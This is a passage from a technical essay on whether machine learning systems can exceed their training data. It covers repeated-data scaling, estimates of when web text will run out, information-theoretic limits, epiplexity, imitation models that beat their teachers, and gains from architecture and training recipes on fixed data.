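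More recent measurements suggest that repeated text is worth less than the 2023 formula predicted. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was still worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about four or five passes when training was short for the size of the network, and after about ten when it was long. Under the older formula, with R* at 15, that point comes after about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared this way ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

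In experiments on a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repeats out, even though the network trained on every example equally often.

Chai and Xiong also calculated when a fixed supply of text stops being useful. For 500 million tokens, they predicted the lowest loss at 164 million weights and 5.3 passes, and found that a larger network or more passes would raise it. This is about as close as the experiments come to P2. Yet Lovelace and colleagues, who also had 500 million tokens, were still getting better models with nearly eight times as much computation. The two teams used different web text and training methods, and Chai and Xiong's calculation covers only networks of up to 361 million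 weights, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a limit found with one set-up may not hold for another.

Repeated data can even be more useful than new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a later stage of training, in which an already trained language model learns from long worked examples of reasoning. For the same number of training steps, repeating a small set many times gave better results than using each example in a larger set once. How much a model can learn from limited text also depends on the training method. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, do better than ordinary models when text is scarce.

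### How much text people have written

The best-known estimate of the supply of new text comes from the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; thoroughly revised in 2024). The revision starts from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. At some 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and about 4 bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

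Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted this estimate for quality and reuse. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on only 10% to 40% of the web text without making their models noticeably worse. Developers can also train on the good text several times, and the researchers used the repeated-data formula to account for this. They capped the gain from repeats at a factor of five, because a larger gain would take a very wasteful number of passes. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the revision, gives the result as about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

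The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, in 2028. The full projection also allows for limits on computing power but has the same median year, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than would be most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. If they do this moderately, the projected date becomes 2027.

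The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the later date. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. The work on repeated passes increased it by another factor of two to five. Since neither finding added new text, the forecast already depends on how well developers can use existing text, and another improvement of that kind could move the date again. Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the estimate since 2024.

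### Only one internet

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the shortage famous in a talk at the NeurIPS conference. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would "unquestionably end". He said computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet", as quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

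The comparison of data to oil is only partly right. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* pointed out that people can copy data, unlike oil. Burning oil also destroys it, whereas a text is still there after a model has trained on it and is worth nearly as much the second time. Sutskever himself believed existing data could take AI further, according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted. But he was right that supply and demand were growing at very different rates. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes web data as growing roughly linearly while the computation used for training grows exponentially.

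Developers have since described the limit in similar terms, often while discussing ways around it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that pre-training would run out of data at some point because the data is "very clearly finite". He had also gathered from Twitter posts that Google's Gemini team had found a way to get more out of pre-training, though such posts are weak evidence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, was more specific in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* in February 2026. He said that a small model can benefit from many more passes over the same data when it learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to each possible answer than when it learns from the correct answers alone.

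The shortage is much worse in some languages than in others. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering one large web collection leaves around 100 million tokens of text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

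AI companies have also begun to buy printed books in bulk. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes orders of between 1,000 and a million books published before 2022, which are attractive because they contain no chatbot text. *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some companies destroy the books, including very rare ones, after scanning them. These purchases show that there is still human text outside the web, but they add little to the total. A million books of 100,000 words each would come to about 0.125 trillion tokens, or less than 0.05% of Epoch AI's estimate.

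A common reply to Sutskever is that the public web is only part of what people produce. Villalobos and colleagues considered several other sources:

- **Private text.** Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would be a serious violation of users' privacy. Several competing companies also control the data.
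- **Images and video.** These come to the equivalent of about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues thought too little to prevent a shortage.
- **Interaction.** A model could learn from its users' messages, from sensors or from the results of experiments.

Even large reserves of data add little time because demand grows so quickly. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only about two and a half years longer. Interaction, by contrast, produces new data for as long as it continues, and some of that data, such as the result of a chemistry experiment, was never in any human text. Villalobos and colleagues thought AI models would probably need to learn this way eventually to surpass human knowledge of the real world. They also expected text written by models to help.

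Progress would not stop at once even if the supply of new text ran out completely. Epoch AI calculated that developers could keep improving models by making them larger and training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. By its estimate, the gains could match those from up to 100 times more computation with enough new text before reaching a plateau. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the growth of AI systems.

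### The sense that P2 needs

If "exhausted" means that a model has seen every example once, P2 is false, since a second pass improves the model almost as much as fresh text would. P2 also doesn't follow from a shortage of human data. A developer who had collected every available page might have trained on each one only once, or might have used a network too small to learn everything that could be learned from them.

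In P2, "exhausted" must therefore mean that, for a particular network and training method, further passes over the data no longer reduce the error on unseen examples. A larger network or stronger weight decay can make the same text useful again, and only P3 could rule out such changes.

This also means that evidence about the size of the internet cannot establish P2. Sutskever and Epoch AI described a limit on the supply of training data, but a defender of P2 would need to show that a particular model had reached the bottom of its loss curve. Researchers have shown this for fairly small models trained on deliberately limited text. Outsiders usually can't check this for the largest commercial models, because some developers don't disclose how much text they used.

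## Whether a learner can get out more than was put in

P1, the claim that a learned system's competence comes only from its training data, rests on the idea that a learner can hardly get more out of its data than the data contains. Two theorems seem to support this idea, one about information and one about the length of computer programs. Both are true, but it is less clear that they limit what a system can learn to do.

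### Two theorems about processing

Suppose a witness sees a fair coin land and reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. A newspaper prints the witness's report, but a misprint reverses the result one time in ten. Mutual information, written I(X;W), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. The result of the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. The witness's report carries 0.53 bits about the toss, and the newspaper carries 0.32. A more careful editor could raise the newspaper's figure, but not above 0.53 if this witness is the only source.

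The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let W be something about the world, X be data about W, and Y be anything made from X by a procedure with no other access to W. Then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

In Karpathy's digit reader, W is the way people write digits, X is the training images and Y is the trained weights. Besides the images, the training procedure used only random starting numbers, which have nothing to do with handwriting. So the weights cannot contain more information about handwriting than the images do.

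The matching result is about Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for it is much shorter than the record itself. For any program f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

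where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The proof is simple: one way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and feed the result to f. A trained network therefore cannot be more complex than its data and its training program put together. The same goes for text that a language model writes, if a program supplies the random choices.

Neither theorem quite proves P1. The right-hand side of the second inequality includes the training program, so some of the complexity can come from that program. The first inequality applies only if the procedure has no other access to W, and Karpathy's shifted copies broke that condition by adding his own knowledge of digits.

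A bigger problem is that both theorems limit information, not skill. The training images contain at least as much information about handwriting as the weights do, but a computer that only stores the images cannot read the address on an envelope. Similarly, the product of two large prime numbers fully determines the two primes, so a computer that finds them adds no information, even if the search takes a year and the answer is valuable. The theorems also give no reason to think that any actual learner has reached the limit.

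### The bootstrap fallacy

An older claim is that no system can produce another more complex than itself. This is nearly a theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that takes no input cannot print a string whose complexity is much greater than the program's length. But a short program that takes coin tosses as input and copies them out quickly exceeds this limit, and its output is useless, so high complexity in this sense doesn't imply any ability.

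A related doctrine among AI researchers considers it a fallacy to think that a machine could go on improving itself without limit. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes this as the "bootstrap fallacy". The doctrine came mainly from experience. For decades researchers built programs meant to improve themselves, and each one stopped improving at a disappointing level. The best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stalled.

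Hall describes two more arguments for the doctrine. The first is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, so perhaps no intelligence can build a machine as clever as itself. The second is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some answers over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, which suggests that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited.

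He countered these arguments with evolution, which by the same reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life, and with science, which has no visible upper limit even though individual scientists do. He found the argument from science most convincing and concluded that unlimited learning is possible.

Hall's examples are good evidence against the doctrine but have little bearing on P1. Scientists keep doing experiments, and natural selection keeps testing new animals, so both take in fresh evidence. Neither shows that a learner can improve using a fixed stock of data. The doctrine is weaker than the conclusion of the four premises, because it denies only that improvement can go on forever.

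### Observers with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept both theorems but argue that the theorems measure the wrong thing because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best chess move in every position from the rules alone. Real observers have to learn chess, as the program AlphaZero did from little more than the rules.

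The simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that might stretch 256 random bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time can try every possible starting value, so for that observer the million bits contain only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with a realistic time limit, the output of a secure generator contains almost as much randomness as a million coin tosses. A deterministic program has therefore increased the information that this observer faces.

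More randomness is of no use to a learner, so Finzi and colleagues needed to separate randomness from structure. They imagine sending a dataset to someone in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the second is whatever further bits the receiver needs to reconstruct this one. A good program makes the second part short. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the shortest total:

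P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of further bits. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure that an observer with that time limit can find. The average number of further bits is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to that observer.

Suppose, for example, that four programs could describe a dataset:

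| Program | Length | Further bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Main patterns | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Main patterns and many details | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Exact simulation | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If the exact simulation takes too long to run, the best choice is the program with the main patterns, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600 bits. An observer with enough time would choose the simulation instead, and the epiplexity would drop to 50 bits. The slower observer has more to learn from the same data because it cannot run the simulation in the time it has.

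Mathematics may be a case where a learner can get out more than was put in. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a short program could produce every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by checking every possible string. The whole collection is therefore simple in Kolmogorov's sense. But nobody has time to learn mathematics that way, so a learner would do better with a longer program that contained the most reusable ideas.

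### Estimating structure from a loss curve

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. The size of the file of weights would greatly overstate how much a network has learned, since an untrained network of the same design fills the same space. They use the loss curve instead:

epiplexity ≈ sum over the training examples of (loss on that example when first seen − loss of the final model on it)

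On a graph, the estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 8 to 4 bits per token over a million tokens, the average excess over the final loss is 2 bits per token and the estimate is 2 million bits. Pure noise gives an estimate of about zero because the loss never falls. A very simple pattern also gives a low estimate, because the loss drops almost at once and then stays flat. The network has to keep improving for a long time to get a high estimate.

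Finzi and colleagues call this loss-curve estimate heuristic. In their more rigorous method, a second network learns from examples that the first one generates, and they count the bits needed to guide the second network's training. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The loss-curve estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the loss-curve estimate is an upper bound on a trained network's description length, under one definition of that length.

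The estimate needs the loss on each example before the network has trained on it. On later passes over the same data, the network may have memorised the example, and the area would then no longer measure what it has learned about the pattern. So the method suits fresh data better than data that is close to exhausted.

### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested their idea on cellular automata, using a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained networks to take a starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

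They compared three rules that take about the same space to write down and the same computation to run:

- **Rule 15** gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the row is simply the starting row moved 48 places. The loss fell quickly and then stopped, so the data had little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.
- **Rule 30** produces a chaotic pattern. The networks made no progress, and the data had a great deal of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity.
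- **Rule 54** produces small shapes that travel and collide. The loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation, and this data had by far the most epiplexity of the three.

Nearly identical programs can therefore produce simple data, noise or rich structure, and a program's length does not indicate which it will produce.

The Game of Life is a better-known automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, shapes that blink, and "gliders" that move across the grid. An observer without time to calculate every step can still predict a lot by learning the shapes, their speeds and what happens when they collide, although none of these appears in the rules. Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life only as an illustration. They ran no experiment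 on it and have not proved that it meets their formal definition of emergence, which requires the slower observer's extra structure to grow without limit as the grid grows.

Their experimental evidence for emergence comes from rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, 16 stages in all. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as computation increased. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly, which is like choosing the exact simulation in the table. Finzi and colleagues think such a drop would be rare with natural data, because no practical amount of computation would let a model simulate the processes that produce human writing.

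In another experiment, a network learned a method that the program generating its data never used. The program had a table with the chance of each of eight symbols following each of the others, and used it to generate sequences of 512 symbols. The researchers showed the network only part of the table, so to predict well it had to read that part and estimate the rest from the symbols so far. Its final loss matched the best possible result from doing both. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. Similarly, a crime writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out.

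These results refute one reading of P1, that a learner can acquire only what someone used to make the data. They are consistent with another reading, that a learner can acquire only what the data contains, because the network learned the travelling shapes of rule 54 from training rows that contained them. But a computer can produce such rows without limit, so data of this kind need not run out.

### Whether the extra structure is any use

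Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns from its data, and that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task. A model could learn a lot about colliding shapes and still be no better at arithmetic.

In their own chess experiment, they trained models on the same games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final board, which is easy to predict by playing the moves through. The other gave the board first, so the model had to work out how the game might have got there. This second format had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models from the second format were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

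Finzi and colleagues found more epiplexity in text than in chess games, and least in images, where more than 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the common observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) compared five kinds of text, from Wikipedia articles to computer code, and found that higher epiplexity was associated with better average results on seven tests (a correlation of 0.88). With only five data points, that correlation is at the edge of statistical significance.

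If computation can create useful structure, training a language model partly on the output of automata should improve it. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported this result with automata that used small random neural networks as rules. Training on 164 million tokens of the automata's output before ordinary text improved later language modelling by up to 6%, and worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text.

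Later tests weakened this result. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced an improvement of 5.4% with the original set-up. When they changed the range of the random numbers from which training starts, both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, and the gap closed. With total computation fixed, training partly on automata or other artificial data never beat training only on text. The models also lost most of what they had learned from the artificial data once training switched to text.

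Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when they added the artificial data to the usual training and text was very scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the extra stage still helped after they tuned the starting numbers for both models, but the advantage disappeared with a billion tokens.

They also compared artificial data with repeated passes over 100 million tokens of natural data, and the repeated passes worked better. But by the usual estimate of computation per token, their budget allowed only about three passes. Early repeats help nearly as much as fresh text, so the natural data was probably far from exhausted. A direct test of P2 would train on the natural data until further passes stopped helping, and only then add the automata. For now, the evidence that a computer can create learnable structure is much stronger than the evidence that this structure improves a language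 model.

### Imitators that beat their teachers

P1 also suggests that a system trained to imitate people cannot do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, examined this for chess. They say that a model transcends its sources if its average reward is higher than that of the best single expert who produced the data:

R(model) > max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

R₁ to R_k are the average rewards of the k experts, such as their chances of winning from a set of test positions.

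Zhang and colleagues first proved that plain imitation cannot achieve this under certain assumptions. Suppose each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any position, and that the model copies the data perfectly. The model then plays each move with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its reward is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k ≤ max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

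An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If three players score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their perfect imitator scores 0.4.

A model trained to imitate players can sometimes play better than they do. In a position with seven legal moves, the players might choose the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A perfect imitator that chooses moves at the same rates also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays the move it considers most likely, it finds the best one every time. This works like a vote among the players, and the best move wins without a majority because the mistakes are spread over six alternatives.

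Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. A common version raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and at 0.25 it reaches about 98%. Zhang and colleagues proved that if always choosing the likeliest move beats the best expert, then choosing moves at any temperature below some positive value also beats that expert.

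The vote fails if more players make the same mistake than find the best move. Suppose that 40% of them fall for a trap, 30% find the best move, and three other moves get 10% each. A model that imitates them perfectly is right 30% of the time, but a model that always plays the most likely move falls for the trap every time. Adding players with the same habits doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same.

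To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each network to games by players up to a certain rating. The networks received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each network on 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

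At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. For the first network, that is about 500 rating points above the best players it learned from, a gap at which the stronger side should score roughly 95% of the points. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement seems to come mostly from a few critical positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It improved the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weaker players often play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

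Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its players were too alike. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. Players in the higher-rated dataset did vary less in their moves. But the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up often, mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation is plausible but not established. The theory has a related gap because nearly every position is new after about 15 moves. No two players have voted on such a position, so the network has to apply what it learned from similar ones.

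This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because thousands of weak players collectively know more than any one of them, and all of that knowledge was in the games. Even if P1 is true of these networks, it does not imply that they can be only as good as their best teacher. Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as the removal of errors and say that it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

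### Specialists and combined knowledge

The proof about plain imitation assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor the rest, and the reverse for medical text, a perfect imitator at the ordinary temperature of 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on each subject, so it outscores both experts.

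Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the kind of voting that worked in chess. They tested both on a large network of facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest.

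In the first test, the experts' mistakes were independent. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts, but a model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the likeliest answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

In the second test, each expert knew some areas better than others, and the researchers varied how closely the experts kept to those areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each knew only 1% of the facts, provided that they wrote mainly about the areas they knew best. This can keep a model from learning a mistake that most people share. Suppose 90 people believe a myth and write one sentence each about it, while 10 specialists write 20 correct sentences each. Then 200 of the 290 sentences are correct, although 90% of the people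 are wrong.

Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. They trained a model with a billion weights on all the separate facts and on 80,000 combined questions whose two facts belonged to the same expert. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Rephrasing the paragraphs in different ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

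When the model wrote down the linking name before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60%. It already had almost every separate fact but had lacked a reliable way to combine two of them. A little more computation therefore produced correct answers that none of its sources could have given. It could not have produced a founder's birthplace that no expert knew and no other fact revealed, and in that case the data processing inequality does set the limit.

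## Changing the architecture or training method while the data stays fixed

The most direct test of P2 and P3 is to keep the data fixed, change how a network trains on it, and see whether the new network does better. Karpathy did this with 7,291 digits and cut the errors by about 60%. Other researchers have done it at much larger scale with photographs, Go games, protein structures and text, mostly without looking at the trained weights.

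### Assumptions built into a network

A network can learn more from each example if its architecture already contains a correct assumption about the data. Karpathy's digit reader contains one because LeCun's team designed it for images. Its first layer has 768 units, each of which adds up weighted inputs. If every unit had its own weight for each of the image's 256 dots, the layer would need 196,608 weights. Instead, each unit receives only a 5-by-5 patch of the image. The units form 12 groups of 64, and the units in a group apply the same 25 weights at different places. The layer therefore needs only 300 weights, plus one adjustable constant per unit. A training image that makes a group better at detecting a slanted stroke in one corner also makes it better at detecting that stroke in the other 63 places.

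Engineers call this a convolutional network. Its design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring dots belong together and that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears. The network did not have to learn either fact from examples, so part of its competence came from its designers, contrary to P1. A false assumption would make the network worse. For example, a network that treated mirror images alike could not distinguish b from d.

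The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, assumes much less about images. It cuts each image into patches and learns from the examples which patches to relate to each other. *ViTAEv2* (2022) describes an attempt to put some of the older assumptions back by adding convolutions to a small transformer. With 20% of the usual training images, the altered network did about as well as a similar network without convolutions did with all of them. (The smaller set got five times as many passes, so both networks trained for the same number of steps.)

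With the full set of images, the additions raised accuracy from 68.7% to 72.6% in a network with fewer than 5 million weights, but only from 83.4% to 83.8% in one with 89 million. The larger network was also trained differently, so size may not fully explain the smaller gain. But a large network can probably learn much of what has to be built into the architecture of a small one.

### ImageNet since 2012

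These accuracies come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade to compare image networks. The standard version has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images, according to *Growing to See* (2026), and each image has one of 1,000 labels.

In 2012 a single copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network with about 60 million weights, labeled 59.3% of the test images correctly. Researchers built deeper networks over the next few years, but in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that extra layers were making networks worse. The deeper networks made more errors even on their training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. In principle, a deeper network could copy a shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues added connections that carry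 the input of each small group of layers past the group and add it to the output, so a group that learns nothing does little harm. In a network with 34 layers, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0% without adding any weights. Networks with these connections are called residual networks, or ResNets, and one with 152 layers reached 78.9%.

Later gains often came from the training recipe alone. In 2021 Ross Wightman and colleagues retrained the 50-layer ResNet with newer methods and raised its score from about 76% to 80.4%, using the same architecture and images. Vision transformers improved even more. Trained only on ImageNet, the original base-sized model scored 77.9%, and a version with three and a half times as many weights scored 76.5%, probably because it overfitted. *Revenge of the ViT* introduced a recipe that borrowed from Wightman's and left the architecture almost unchanged. The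 new recipe raised the base model's score to 83.8% and the larger one's to 84.5%.

| Network | Year | Test images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 59.3% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 2015 | 76.7% |
| The same ResNet, new recipe | 2021 | 80.4% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 2020 | 77.9% |
| Nearly the same transformer, new recipe | 2022 | 83.8% |
| ViT-5, base size | 2026 | 84.2% |
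| PeCo, huge size | 2021 | 88.3% |

In *PeCo*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2021) reported the highest figure in the table and said they had used only ImageNet data. Their network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the training images, then learned the labels. This extracts more from the same images. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits, so all 1.28 million labels would fit in 1.6 megabytes. The images contain far more information, so a network that has learned everything it can from the labels may still have a lot to learn from the pixels.

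*Improving Visual Representation Learning through Perceptual Understanding* (2022) reports a slightly higher figure, 88.6%, but its set-up included a separately pre-trained network. Progress without extra data seems to have slowed since then. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached 86.0% with their best model, although they were modernising a simple architecture and not aiming for a record.

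Part of the reason may be the test itself. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) points out that some of ImageNet's labels are wrong and some images show several objects, so nobody expects a score of 100%. Researchers have published corrected labels for the test images. On these, AlexNet scores 62.9%, according to an archived leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet real*, and the largest network in *ViTAEv2* scores 91.2%. The ViTAEv2 network therefore makes about three quarters fewer errors than AlexNet with the same training images. It also scores slightly higher than two earlier networks trained on private collections of 300 million and 3 billion images.

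The improvement was real, at least up to 2019, and not just the result of researchers testing thousands of networks on the same 50,000 images and keeping whichever happened to do well. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by collecting a new test set in the same way as the original. Every network did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, and networks that had gained on the old test gained at least as much on the new one.

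### Go games and proteins

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, includes a smaller but better controlled experiment. The researchers trained four network designs on the last 2 million games from an earlier run. Two designs were ordinary convolutional networks and two were residual networks. In each pair, one used separate networks to choose moves and predict the winner, and the other used a single network for both.

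The residual design improved the program's play by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two tasks added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points higher should score about 97%. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting the winner, which mattered more in play. The games may have suited the winning design best, because they came from a program that already used it.

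DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, are a more famous but less clean example. AlphaFold 1 predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produced the shape directly. Its architecture repeatedly compared related sequences with the estimated relations between pairs of amino acids, and it processed those pairs in triangles because the distances among any three amino acids have to be consistent.

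AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 learned from almost the same stock of known protein structures. AlphaFold 1 used structures public by mid-March 2018, and AlphaFold 2 used those public by the end of April that year. In the field's blind prediction contest, held every two years, AlphaFold 1's median score on the hardest proteins was 58.9 out of 100 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2's was 87.0 in 2020. The proteins differed between the contests, but that hardly explains a gap of 28 points.

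However, the data was not completely fixed. Both programs also used large databases of sequences whose structures nobody had determined. These help because two amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold 2 had a larger collection of such sequences, and it also trained on structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted for about 350,000 of them. DeepMind reported that the architecture was highly accurate even without this step, though the step improved it further. So most of the gain probably came from the new design, but AlphaFold is weaker evidence against P2 than the Go experiment.

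### Two hundred million tokens of text

Unlike the researchers above, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) set out to exhaust their data first in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, but not in computation, and tried to get the lowest possible loss on unseen text.

They first tried the usual approach of more passes over the text and larger networks. Too many passes or too many weights made the loss rise. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. The best loss was 3.75 (a perplexity of about 43). For this training method, the text was exhausted in the sense P2 requires.

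They then made three changes:

- **Stronger weight decay.** The usual setting is 0.1. The best setting for the larger networks was 3.2, about thirty times as high, with 8 passes over the text. Larger networks now did better than smaller ones again, and the loss followed the formula 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of weights in billions. No network trained this way should get below 3.43, and one with 1.4 billion weights is already within about 0.04 of that.
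- **Several networks.** Kim and colleagues trained copies of a network with 300 million weights from different random starting numbers and averaged their predictions. The predicted limit for a very large number of copies was 3.34. Just three copies did better than the 3.43 predicted for a single network of unlimited size.
- **Members that overfit.** The best settings for a single network were not the best for a member of a group. With about twice as many passes and half the weight decay, each member fitted the text too closely, but the average improved. For many large networks together, the predicted limit was 3.17, a perplexity of about 24.

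Averaging may help because there is often more than one way to recognise the same thing. One network might learn to recognise cars by their wheels and another by their windows, depending on the random start, and the average can use both.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the usual method would have needed 2.29 times as much text to reach the same loss as strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match all the changes combined. Both estimates depend on extrapolating to networks of unlimited size. For the networks they actually trained, the usual method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the best single network and 3.75 times as much to match the best group of five.

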